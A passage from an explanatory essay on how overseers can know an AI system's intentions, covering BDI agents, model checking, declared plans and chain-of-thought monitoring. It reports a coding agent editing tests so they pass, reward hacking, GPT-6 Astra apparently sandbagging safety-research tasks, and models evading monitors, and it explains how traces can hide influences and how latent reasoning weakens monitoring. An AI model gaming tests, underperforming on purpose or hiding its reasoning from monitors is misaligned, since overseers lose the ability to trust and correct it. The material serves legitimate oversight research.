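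*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a similar case in a nuclear waste store. A rover taking radiation readings detects an obstacle on its way to one point and goes to a different point instead. When asked why, it can answer that its sensors show an obstacle and that it must not collide with one, and it can attach a picture for the operator to check. All the rover's information passes through the part of the program that makes decisions, so the part that writes explanations can access it too.

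An inspector could also ask the rover why it can't go to a point too close to a drum of waste. The rover would test the instruction internally, without moving, and report which rule prevented it. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built any of this, and they expected the internal test to require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle.

### Proving what a machine will choose

An inspector who asked such questions one at a time would never cover every situation the rover might meet. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use model checking, in which a program tests every possible run of a piece of software against a stated property. Their checker runs the agent's own code and can read its stored beliefs and goals, so the property can be about why the machine acts as well as what it does.

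For the delivery robot, one useful property is that whenever it believes the east corridor is blocked, it does not intend to go that way. In logical notation this is

□(B blocked ⇒ ¬I east)

where □ means "at every moment" (here, at the end of every cycle), B means "the robot believes that", ⇒ means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and I means "the robot intends to go".

A more traditional safety property would be □¬collision, meaning that the robot never collides with anything. To prove that, engineers would need a model of the building, the people in it and the robot's brakes. Dennis and colleagues object that every such model contains assumptions that its users, and even its builders, may not notice. They propose replacing □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B¬bad, "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening". They work out what information the agent's sensors could send it,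 and the checker then tries every combination. For the delivery robot, it would try an obstacle and no obstacle in each corridor at every step, without assuming anything about how often corridors are blocked.

The resulting guarantee covers the machine's decisions but not their effects. It would still help investigators after an accident. If the robot ran into something in the east corridor, they could rule out that it had decided to go that way while believing the corridor was blocked, and would then look for a false belief or a mechanical fault. The intention quotient, by comparison, sometimes gave investigators no verdict.

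The proof does not show that the sensors work. If they can't detect a glass door, the robot will drive into it without violating the property. A robot that could not detect obstacles at all would also satisfy the property, because it would never believe that a corridor was blocked. Engineers have to test the sensors, motors and brakes separately. Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* also considers how to check assumptions about the surroundings while the machine is running. If a proof relied on the robot stopping within half a metre, for example, a separate program could measure every stop and raise an alarm when one was too long.

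### Explainable agency

The delivery robot can explain what it is doing now, but the last step of each cycle removes plans it has finished. By the evening, its stack will contain nothing about the west corridor. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, are interested in machines that have to account for themselves later, such as a military robot that completes a mission on its own and then answers a supervisor's questions. They use the term "explainable agency" for the general ability to explain decisions and the reasoning behind them, and they require four things of such a machine:

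1. It can explain how it chose its plan, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it preferred one.
2. It can report what it did, in as much detail as the listener wants, and relate its actions to its goals and plans.
3. It can explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and discuss what it would have done in other circumstances.
4. It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

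To do this, they argue, a machine needs an episodic memory, a lasting record of the options it considered, the actions it took and the events that made it revise its plans. It also needs a way to find the relevant parts of that record when someone asks a question. With such a memory, the delivery robot could report its detour and the obstacle that caused it, but it would explain its choice less well. It could name waiting as the alternative, but the only reason it could give for not waiting is that its programmers ranked moving higher, since it never estimated how long either option would take.

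Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all four abilities. They suggest evaluating explanations by asking people to rate the explanations' clarity and their own trust in the machine, and by testing whether people can predict the machine's later behaviour. The prediction test seems more useful for oversight, since a fluent but false explanation could get good ratings for clarity and trust.

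### Objections to reading intentions off a program

One worry about BDI agents is that calling part of a program a goal does not make it one. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" "wishful mnemonics". He thought they misled no one more than the programmers who used them. In a passage quoted on the web page *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he recommends that programmers call the main loop of such a program "G0034" instead, and then see whether they can convince anyone that G0034 does part of what the grander name described.

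The delivery robot partly meets this challenge. If a programmer renamed its goal G0034, the robot would still look for another route to Room 12 when the first was blocked, and would still stop looking once it had delivered the parcel. Its adopted plans also resemble intentions as Bratman describes them, because the robot keeps to them and works out its next steps from them. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) adds that a BDI agent's current intentions limit what it attends to. McDermott's criticism would, however, fully apply to a program that displayed an entry called "GOAL" but never used it to choose an action.

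Dennis and colleagues also define belief and intention narrowly. In their checker, an agent believes something if that follows from the agent's stored beliefs, and it intends something if that is among its goals and it has selected a plan to achieve it. People usually mean much more than this by "intends", so an operator who reads that the robot intends to reach Room 12 should not conclude that it knows what a room is or why anyone wants the parcel.

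A harder problem is that an entry may not mean what its reader supposes. Suppose the robot's program stores "east corridor blocked" whenever the distance sensor detects something less than a metre away for three seconds. If two people stopped there to talk, the robot would report its belief accurately, but an operator might imagine a fallen cabinet and send someone to move it. Similarly, "parcel delivered" might mean only that the tray has become lighter, which would also happen if someone stole the parcel. A proof would not reveal either misunderstanding, because the checker uses the same entries.

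Engineers can reduce this problem by making the rules behind each entry available. Some of the systems that Dennis and colleagues describe use a separate component to turn sensor measurements into the simple statements the agent reasons about, and an operator could inspect its rules. Similarly, the picture that Luckcuck and colleagues would attach to the rover's answer lets the operator see what the rover counted as an obstacle. Both remedies work only if the operator suspects that the word might be misleading. Several science and engineering graduates misread R5 even with an accurate diagram in front of them.

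The most serious limitation is that machines that learn their behaviour have no such record. One response, proposed by Luckcuck and colleagues, is to use learning only for tasks such as recognising objects in images, and leave the choice of destination to a BDI agent. The rover could then explain why it changed course, though not why its image software classified a shadow as an obstacle.

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys ways to combine the two approaches more closely. How much the record can explain depends on which parts of the machine are learned. If a learned component chose between the delivery robot's west route and waiting, the stack would still show which plan it chose, but the reason for the choice would be inside the learned component.

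This kind of division suits a rover with a limited set of tasks. It is much harder to apply to the coding agent that edited the tests, because nobody can write a plan in advance for every fault in every program. The language model both chooses the agent's goals and methods and carries them out, so no separate part of the program records the agent's intention.

### Declared plans for learned systems

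An overseer can still require a learned system to state its plan before it acts. The coding agent might declare that it will change the rounding function, run the tests and leave the test file alone. The delivery robot's program selects actions from its stack, but the coding agent may write a plan and then do something else, so something outside the agent has to enforce the plan.

A separate program could compare each action with the declaration and stop the agent if it tried to edit the test file. The program would treat the mismatch as a fault whether the agent had lied, changed its plan or forgotten it, much as Anscombe's shopper has made a mistake if his basket doesn't match his list. If the agent discovered that a test was wrong, it could submit a revised plan and wait for approval. The program also needs a record of the agent's actions, and the agent must not be able to alter that record.

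This arrangement is attractive for systems whose reasoning is hard to inspect, because the overseer does not need to know why the agent acted. But an agent that declares only that it will make the tests pass can fulfill that declaration by editing the expected outputs, so the programmer would have to ask for details that a program can check, such as which files the agent will change. Even if the agent follows a detailed plan exactly, the plan may serve a purpose the agent has not stated.

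In *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*, Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff (2026) propose a shared register of intentions for factories where many autonomous systems use the same power, space and equipment. They argue that engineers currently translate a goal such as "keep energy use below 80% of the peak" into machine settings, and the reason for the settings is lost. Two systems may then work against each other without either having a record of the conflict, or a machine may keep working on a cancelled order. In their design, each entry contains a goal, a general strategy, the limits that must hold and the circumstances in which the intention applies.

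The researchers built a small prototype and tried it on one scenario. A production scheduler stated that it would run a high-temperature batch from 14:00 to 16:00, drawing about 92% of peak load. An energy manager stated that the total load must stay below 80% from 13:00 to 17:00. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, turned the two sentences into entries using a fixed vocabulary, and ordinary software compared them. The software found that the batch would exceed the limit by 12 percentage points and suggested using less power or waiting until 17:00. In a simple simulation of the plant's power supply, running the batch as planned broke the limit, while running it later did not.

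The prototype therefore compared declarations only with each other, before anything ran, and not with what the machines went on to do. If the scheduler had declared a load well below the limit and then drawn 92%, the prototype would have found no conflict. Markaj and colleagues sketch a second function that would infer a machine's intention from its operation and compare it with the declared one, but leave this to future work. They also describe using the register without declarations, by inferring intentions from machine settings and schedules, which depends on the same missing function.

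The test provides little evidence of how reliably the language model interprets declarations, because it involved only two sentences and the researchers saved the model's output so that the result would be the same every time. If the model misread an operator's goal, the register would contain an intention that nobody had, and later checks would use it. Markaj and colleagues plan to have operators confirm each entry before the machines act on it, but they have not built this step. They also have not connected the prototype to real industrial controllers or worked out how it would establish which machine had made a declaration. The register's suggestions would not be binding, so a person or the machine concerned could reject them.

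Some of the missing comparisons would be fairly easy to add. A meter could show whether the scheduler kept to its declared load, and a file log could show whether the coding agent left the tests alone. A declared goal such as "maximise output" is harder to check, because low output might be due to a different goal, a broken machine or late materials. To tell these apart, an observer would have to estimate what a machine with the declared goal would have done in the same circumstances, which requires the same kinds of assumptions as inverse planning.

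## When a machine must write its reasoning in order to act

The coding agent's program doesn't record its intention, but the language model that runs it writes a reasoning trace, and may be unable to solve hard problems without one. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper leaves the partial results behind, even if nobody asked for an explanation. If a machine also has to write out its working, an overseer who reads the text can see part of what the machine is doing, even when the machine would benefit from hiding it. Korbak and colleagues set out this argument in 2025, and it is the strongest one for trusting reasoning traces.

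### How many steps fit into one pass

A language model computes each new piece of text in one pass through a network of stacked layers. Each layer revises a long list of numbers for every piece of text so far and passes the lists to the next layer. After the top layer, the model uses the last list to choose what to write. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which ordinarily has a fixed number of layers. That number limits how many steps the model can compute in sequence within a pass.

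The serial depth of a calculation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. It can be smaller than the total number of steps. Adding up 16 numbers takes 15 additions, but eight people could do it in four rounds by adding eight pairs at the same time, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Extra people would be of little help in a calculation that starts with 7 and repeats the same procedure ten times: square the number, add 1 and keep the last three digits. The results are 50, 501, 2, 5, 26, 677, 330, 901, 802 and 205, and each one is needed to calculate the next.

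Suppose a network has enough layers for four of these steps in one pass. If it has to answer immediately, it reaches 5 and must guess the rest. If it can make notes, it writes down 5, feeds that number into its first layer, and reaches 901 on the next pass. It writes that down too, and a third pass takes it to 205.

Later passes can also use numbers that earlier passes left in the layers, but each layer can draw only on what lower layers computed about the earlier text. Results from higher layers can get back to lower ones only through the written text. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of steps must go through the text at some point, and they cite a proof that writing out its reasoning makes a transformer strictly more powerful.

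An observer who read the notes in this example would see only two of the nine intermediate results. The rest stay inside the network.

### From serial depth to oversight

The argument for monitoring traces has three premises, including this fact about transformers:

1. The most severe harms, such as sabotage that has to escape notice for a long time, require planning, and planning takes many dependent steps.
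2. A transformer cannot fit that many steps into one pass, so it has to carry intermediate results in its written text.
3. People can read this text by default, because the model learned to write from human language and tends to use words in its own notes much as people do.

If all three premises hold, a machine that plans serious harm will leave some of its reasoning where a monitor can read it. Korbak and colleagues call the last two together the "externalized reasoning property".

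They also describe where each premise could fail. Some dangerous acts need little thought, especially once people routinely trust machines with important decisions. A machine that approves large payments could do great damage with one "yes". A machine that has to write some of its reasoning may still leave out the incriminating part. Developers can also change the design that imposes the limit on steps.

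Korbak and colleagues separately claim that models have a propensity to write out their reasoning even on tasks they could do without it. Much of the practical success of trace monitoring may come from this propensity. Models that exploited flaws in a scoring procedure have written "Let's hack" in their traces, though they probably could have exploited the flaws without writing it. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the evidence for monitoring is due to necessity and how much to propensity.

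The difference matters because a habit is easier to change than a network's depth. A developer who penalises long traces to save money may train the habit away, and a model that detects monitoring may drop it on its own. Neither change would let the network in the example reach 205 in one pass.

The coding agent that edited the tests is a poor example for the necessity argument, because copying the program's output into the test file takes very little reasoning. If the agent wrote in its trace that this would be faster than finding the fault, it did so out of habit, and an agent without that habit could make the same edit without writing down its reason. The need to write out reasoning protects the programmer more against elaborate actions, such as a deception that the agent has to keep consistent over many files and several days.

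### Necessary traces that leave out an influence

Even when a model cannot do a task without its trace, the trace may not contain what the monitor is looking for. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). They were responding to Scott Emmons and colleagues, who had argued in 2025 that the known failures of trace monitoring came from tasks on which the model did not need a trace, where it may already have its answer and the trace may only justify it. Emmons and colleagues expected monitoring to work where the trace was necessary.

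Bürger and colleagues object that a model may need its trace for one part of a task and not for another. Their example is a model that diagnoses a patient, with a monitor that has to tell whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis. They distinguish four levels:

- At Level 0, the model may be able to reach the diagnosis without writing anything.
- At Level 1, it needs the trace to reach the diagnosis, perhaps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but age could still enter the answer in a single pass after that.
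- At Level 2, age cannot affect the answer separately from the trace. It might, for example, tilt many of the written steps slightly.
- At Level 3, the model has to spend a run of consecutive passes mainly on the patient's age. The researchers write this as 3.m, where m is the minimum number of passes.

Each level includes the requirements of the ones before it. The necessity argument is most convincing at Level 3, where the behavior the monitor is meant to detect itself requires a lot of reasoning.

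To measure how often an attribute such as age or sex influenced the answer, the researchers ran the model with the attribute in the prompt and again with that sentence removed. If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the attribute and p₀ the share without it, then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is a lower bound on the share of correct answers to which the attribute must have contributed. Another language model then read the traces that led to correct answers and judged whether each one used the attribute in its reasoning or merely repeated it from the prompt. The monitorability score is the share of these traces that used the attribute, divided by R, with a maximum of 1.

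Suppose the model diagnoses a patient correctly in 50% of runs when it is given the patient's sex, and in 40% when it is not. R is then 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. If only 5% of the traces behind correct answers use the patient's sex, the score is 5% / 20%, or 0.25, and the traces omit the patient's sex in at least three quarters of the cases where it made a difference.

The researchers counted a trace as necessary if the model, when made to answer immediately without writing one, gave the correct answer with a probability below 1%. This required hard tasks with many possible answers, so they used three sets of records: thyroid patients with one of 10 diagnoses, synthetic patients with one of 48 illnesses, and Olympic athletes whose sport, out of 14, the model had to work out from facts such as height, weight and country. For each prompt version they scored, they sampled 1,000 traces to select the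 cases with a large enough effect and another 1,000 to calculate the score, because using the same traces for both would have biased the result. They also labelled the use of attributes in 30 traces by hand, and agreed with the judging model on 93% to 95% of the labels.

The clearest failures came from the thyroid records. With Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, the patient's sex contributed to at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a trace, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone) to at least 24%. The traces almost never used either one, so both scores were close to zero. Sex and age also scored well below 1 on the synthetic patients. Two other shortfalls, one in the Olympic records, were small enough to be due to chance.

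These results put the failures at Level 1 or higher. To see whether they reached Level 2, Bürger and colleagues took traces that the model had written without being given the attribute and found the point in each where its answer had settled. They inserted the attribute there, left the trace unchanged and asked for the answer. If sex could act separately from the trace, adding it at this point should have changed the answer about as much as including it from the start. Adding sex there had only about 7% of that effect, and adding the thyroxine entry had about 14%. Most of the influence therefore passed through the written reasoning, although a reader would hardly ever have found it there. How this happens is still an open question.

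Bürger and colleagues studied only benign behaviour. Nobody had trained these models to hide the influence of a patient's sex, which is a legitimate factor in a diagnosis. None of the models had more than 31 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model could also get a perfect score by calling every attribute influential. The method assesses large numbers of traces together, so it cannot show that any particular trace left something out.

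The experiment nevertheless shows that a trace can be necessary without being monitorable. It mostly does not address long, deliberate plans. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at Level 3 when m is large, provided that training has not pushed the model to hide its reasoning. They think Emmons and colleagues were probably testing that level when they found perfect or nearly perfect detection. An overseer of the coding agent thus has some reason to expect an elaborate scheme to appear in the trace. The overseer has much less reason to expect the agent to write that it ended a long and genuine search for the fault a little early because its training had rewarded passing tests.

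Something like this may have happened with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the tasks presented as safety research and 16% on the others. In most of the working sessions where OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem, the trace contained no obvious decision to do worse. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model found the tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse openly. The comparison did not establish whether Astra needed its trace for these tasks, so it cannot be assigned to one of the four levels.

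### Recurrent depth and latent reasoning

The second premise, that long reasoning has to go through text, holds only while a single pass remains short. Developers can lengthen a pass without adding layers by using recurrent depth, in which a model passes information through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next piece of text. If the network in the squaring example ran its layers twice, it could do eight steps in a pass. It would write 901 and then 205, and would no longer need the note with the 5. If it ran them three times, it could do all ten steps without any notes.

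Running a model's layers in a loop increases the computation for each piece of text without making the model larger, because the same layers do the extra work. For an observer, this has much the same effect as adding more layers, although a developer with a working loop can try running it more times.

Recurrent depth is one form of latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate results forward as internal numbers instead of words. Another form feeds the list of numbers from the network's final layer back in as input, where a written word would normally go, so the trace shows nothing for that step. A written word is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 pieces, while the list contains thousands of numbers, so the model can carry far more information from one step to the next. People can't read the list the way they read a sentence, and those who worry about these designs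 call it "neuralese".

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that models of this kind might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. They also suggested studying hybrid designs, which would do some of their reasoning internally and keep the rest visible.

### What GPT-6 Astra can do without a trace

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning trace and better at controlling what the trace contains. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning in text that seemed to be about something else. In line with the necessity argument, the company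 therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

How much protection this gives depends on how much Astra can do without writing. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says better pretraining, the first stage of training on a large body of text, has made models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". He gives this as one of three reasons the company can rely less and less on trace monitoring. The other two are that models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that their reasoning now mixes with messages to people and other machines, which developers do have to supervise.

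Outside researchers have tried to measure how well models work without writing out their reasoning. They use a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. The UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at about 30 minutes on mathematics problems. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the institute cautioned that it had little time for testing and that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

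*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers more kinds of task, testing the model on 37 sets of problems. Astra was told to answer immediately, and the paper confirms that the model produced no hidden reasoning. On a task that requires following a chain of lookups, Astra got everything right, even with ten lookups in a row, while GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. On ARC-AGI-2, a test made of abstract visual puzzles, the score rose from 1% to 55%. But Astra solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are similar but involve arithmetic.

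The researchers could not calculate a reliable horizon from these results because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets and there were too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. The 31 sets with short answers alone give a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 minutes to well beyond the longest task. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. The same group had estimated 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

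The 19-minute figure therefore depends heavily on data the researchers made up, as one reader objected. The researchers replied that it would be surprising if Astra could do a day's work without notes, and that other reasonable assumptions gave central estimates between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. Nearly all of these are several times the figure for GPT-5.5, so there was fairly clearly an increase, though its size is uncertain.

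A time horizon is not a count of steps, however. A model that remembers a useful theorem can immediately answer a question that would take a person half an hour, perhaps with a very short chain of reasoning. A chain of ten lookups may also have less serial depth than it appears, because a network can combine neighbouring lookups in parallel, as the people adding 16 numbers did. Astra's results show that it gets more done in a pass, which could happen with the same number of layers if each layer did more. This weakens the second premise without any change to the design. The number of harmful tasks that need written reasoning depends on both how much a model can do in one step and how many steps it has.

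Readers of the estimate disagreed about the danger. One argued that even four minutes' worth of silent planning is enough to consider escaping and choose actions that look harmless, and that a machine on a long task could do this any number of times. Another thought that, at a competent company, an hour's worth would not be enough to plan an ambitious project or evade good monitors, but found the trend very worrying.

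OpenAI tested its more hopeful conclusion by asking Astra to solve mathematics problems, without alerting a monitor, while it worked on another task. According to the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor that read both its trace and its actions, and was looking for irrelevant mathematics, detected this every time. This supports the necessity argument for work that has to appear in the text and is easy to recognise there.

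According to the commentary, the same would probably not be true of misconduct in general. A conspirator whose notebook the police will read can still use it for train times, as long as he leaves out the plot. Similarly, a machine might need its trace to carry out a harmful task but write down only the parts that look ordinary. Bürger and colleagues also distinguish a trace that is necessary for the answer from one that is necessary for the thing being monitored. OpenAI's mathematics test is an example of the second kind, which is favourable for monitoring, because the forbidden work itself required writing.

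### How deep Astra's computation is

Around the time of Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of its development. Several safety researchers reacted with alarm. Pachocki replied within hours, writing that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces his statement.

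A computation graph maps which calculations feed into which, and its depth is the length of its longest path. If GPT-4 could do four squaring steps in a pass, a model twice as deep could do eight, but it would still need notes for a long calculation. So if Pachocki is right, Astra is still subject to the limit that the necessity argument depends on, though that limit may be up to twice as high as it was.

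Pachocki's statement does not confirm that Astra runs any of its layers more than once, and it gives no number of loops. A plain network with up to twice as many layers would fit the statement equally well. Outsiders know the stated ratio but not the depth, and they cannot check either. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's architecture secret when it released that model. Tomek Korbak, who was then at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading laboratory trained a large recurrent model would be one of the darkest in AI, and that "this day is not today". But Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* states as fact that OpenAI changed its architecture so that models can think for longer before each piece of the trace.

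Critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, accepted that the amount of hidden reasoning in Astra seemed limited, but his main concern was that OpenAI would naturally increase it until the model reasoned almost entirely in internal numbers. His colleague Buck Shlegeris pointed out that a company with a working version of the technique could choose to use far more of it. Pachocki's figure covers only present models, so it doesn't rule this out. If each new model were twice as deep as the last, the fifth new model would be 32 times as deep as the starting model.

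The commentator xuan thought the alarm was excessive, because researchers had known about looped transformers for years and a few loops do much the same thing as a few more layers. A model that did the equivalent of about 100 passes before writing anything would worry xuan, who thought this unlikely because such models are hard to train. That prediction about engineering could soon prove wrong.

Greenblatt, Pachocki and Shlegeris had all put their names to the paper by Korbak and colleagues. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had thereby joined in asking developers to report on this property of their models.

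OpenAI's staff attributed the fall in monitorability to Astra's greater intelligence rather than its architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that this is the whole explanation, because the fall was larger than expected from earlier trends. It also notes that the company's explanation would be worse news, since a developer can reverse a design change but is unlikely to agree to make its models less capable.

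### OpenAI's study of the whole training process

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data written by other models affect two proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model reasons without a trace, which bears on whether the trace is necessary. The second is controllability, or how well the model can change the form or content of its trace when asked.

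Pretraining affects the first proxy. The study finds that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a trace. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among ten equally likely pieces. The main purpose of pretraining is to reduce perplexity, so ordinary progress also improves reasoning without a trace, even if nobody aims for that.

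Some architectural changes also improve reasoning without a written trace, as we would expect from the argument from serial depth if they let a model do more before it writes. This complicates what OpenAI's staff said in September but does not contradict it, because architecture can affect silent reasoning in general and still have contributed little to the difference between Astra and Sol.

The study finds that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability, the other proxy. Earlier in the year, by contrast, a study described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* had found that reinforcement learning sharply reduced controllability. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that training data could also matter because it may now include many accounts of laboratories monitoring traces, from which a model could learn that somebody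 is likely to be reading its traces.

OpenAI's researchers call both measures imperfect proxies. The measures capture a model's abilities rather than its usual behavior. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning by default, so a monitor loses nothing. A model that can rearrange its trace on request may never do so to deceive anyone. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the researchers stress that this ability does not prove intentional deception, and in some of their tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors.

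The researchers still conclude that the two proxies together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. That seems reasonable, because the proxies correspond to different defences. A model that can reason silently has less need to write its reasoning down, and one that can control its trace has more choice about what to write when it must. Either change alone would leave the other defence in place. But the conclusion is a forecast about future models, and direct tests of monitors are better evidence about any particular model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

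Later results have so far fit the forecast. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Monitors that read GPT-6.2 Astra's actions as well as its trace could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Developers can keep more of the reasoning in text by using a smaller model and letting it write more. Inc. Russia describes earlier research by OpenAI in which a relatively small model with a long trace sometimes matched a more powerful one with a short trace. In the squaring example, an observer can see more of the shallower network's work. That network can do only four steps in a pass, so it has to write down 5 and 901 on its way to 205, while a network that can do eight steps writes down only 901 before reaching the same answer.

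The disadvantage is cost, because the model makes another pass for every piece of text it writes. Suppose a small model costs one unit per piece and needs 10,000 pieces for a task, while a large model costs five units per piece and needs 1,000. The small model then costs twice as much, and its user probably waits longer. The exchange also works only on tasks the small model can do, which may not include the hardest ones, where an overseer would most want a long trace to read.

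## Whether the stated reason is the one that moved the machine

The coding agent may give a good reason for editing the tests and still have acted on a different one. Psychologists found this problem in people decades before anyone could question a language model, and researchers now use similar methods to study it in machines.

### The stockings and the swinging cord

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked directly.

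They also describe an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, which resembles the recent tests on language models even more closely. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. When someone got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging as he walked about the room. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some participants had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had already found to be useless. All of them said this hint had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had.

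Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgment often don't consult any memory of how they reached it, but ask themselves what would plausibly cause such a judgment. They are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having people read a job application, rate the applicant, and estimate how far details such as her looks or a spilled cup of coffee had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the application, predicted the effects of the same details. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects and the outsiders' predictions had one of 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement. For the other three ratings, the readers' estimates had correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly.

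Nisbett and Wilson argued from this result that a person's report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could say from a general description of the situation. A correct report is not enough, since the outsiders were correct about intelligence too.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't be used to estimate how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article "mixed". It may be the most cited article in recent consciousness studies, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues knew of no experimental programme that had continued its work.

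### Authority over a plan

Nisbett and Wilson make an exception for intentions. They allow that someone may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention when an observer does not, and they treat people's knowledge of their own plans as better than an observer's. A shopper at the display knew that she was looking for the best pair and which pair she had picked, but not what had made that pair look best. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptical readings of the experiment confuse the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding.

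The coding agent could be in the same position as the shopper. It could correctly report its plan, "I changed the expected outputs so that the tests would pass," without knowing what caused it to have that plan, such as training that rewarded passing tests. A programmer who wants to stop this edit needs to know the plan, while a developer who wants to prevent similar edits needs to know the cause.

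Anscombe's claim that agents know what they are doing without observation is about plans. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), proposes a reason why agents should have this authority. Someone asked what she is going to do normally answers by considering what to do, rather than by searching her mind for an existing intention. Her answer carries authority because she makes up her mind in giving it. A gambler who has resolved to quit could instead predict his own behaviour from his record, but he would then be speaking as an observer, using evidence about himself. On Moran's account, poor introspection does not directly threaten an agent's authority, because that authority does not come from introspection.

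Peter Carruthers takes the opposite view in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that we learn of our own decisions and intentions by interpreting what we can sense of ourselves, such as inner speech, mental images and movements, using the same faculty we use to interpret other people. We have more evidence than an observer has, and we interpret it so quickly that the result feels like direct knowledge.

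Research on "choice blindness" by Johansson and colleagues gives Carruthers some support. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and explained a choice they had never made. This goes further than the stockings study, since these people were wrong about what they had chosen as well as why. A follower of Moran could reply that they were tricked about a past choice, and that an agent's authority concerns what it is doing now or has decided to do.

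A researcher could test both accounts on a language-model agent. If Moran's account carries over, stating a plan should help settle what the agent does. This is possible because the agent reads its own statement as it continues, and the researcher could check a log of its actions to see how often it kept to the plan. To test Carruthers's account, the researcher could give a second model the record of the agent's work and ask it to explain the edit. If its explanations were as accurate as the agent's, the agent would be interpreting itself from the outside, as the job-application readers apparently did.

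### Planting a hint

To check whether a report names the real cause of an answer, a researcher has to know the cause from another source. Maier knew it because he had swung the cord himself. In the equivalent experiment on a language model, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to one option, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

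Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models they tested, such as GPT-3.5, often followed the pattern to a wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the pattern. These models predate reasoning models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

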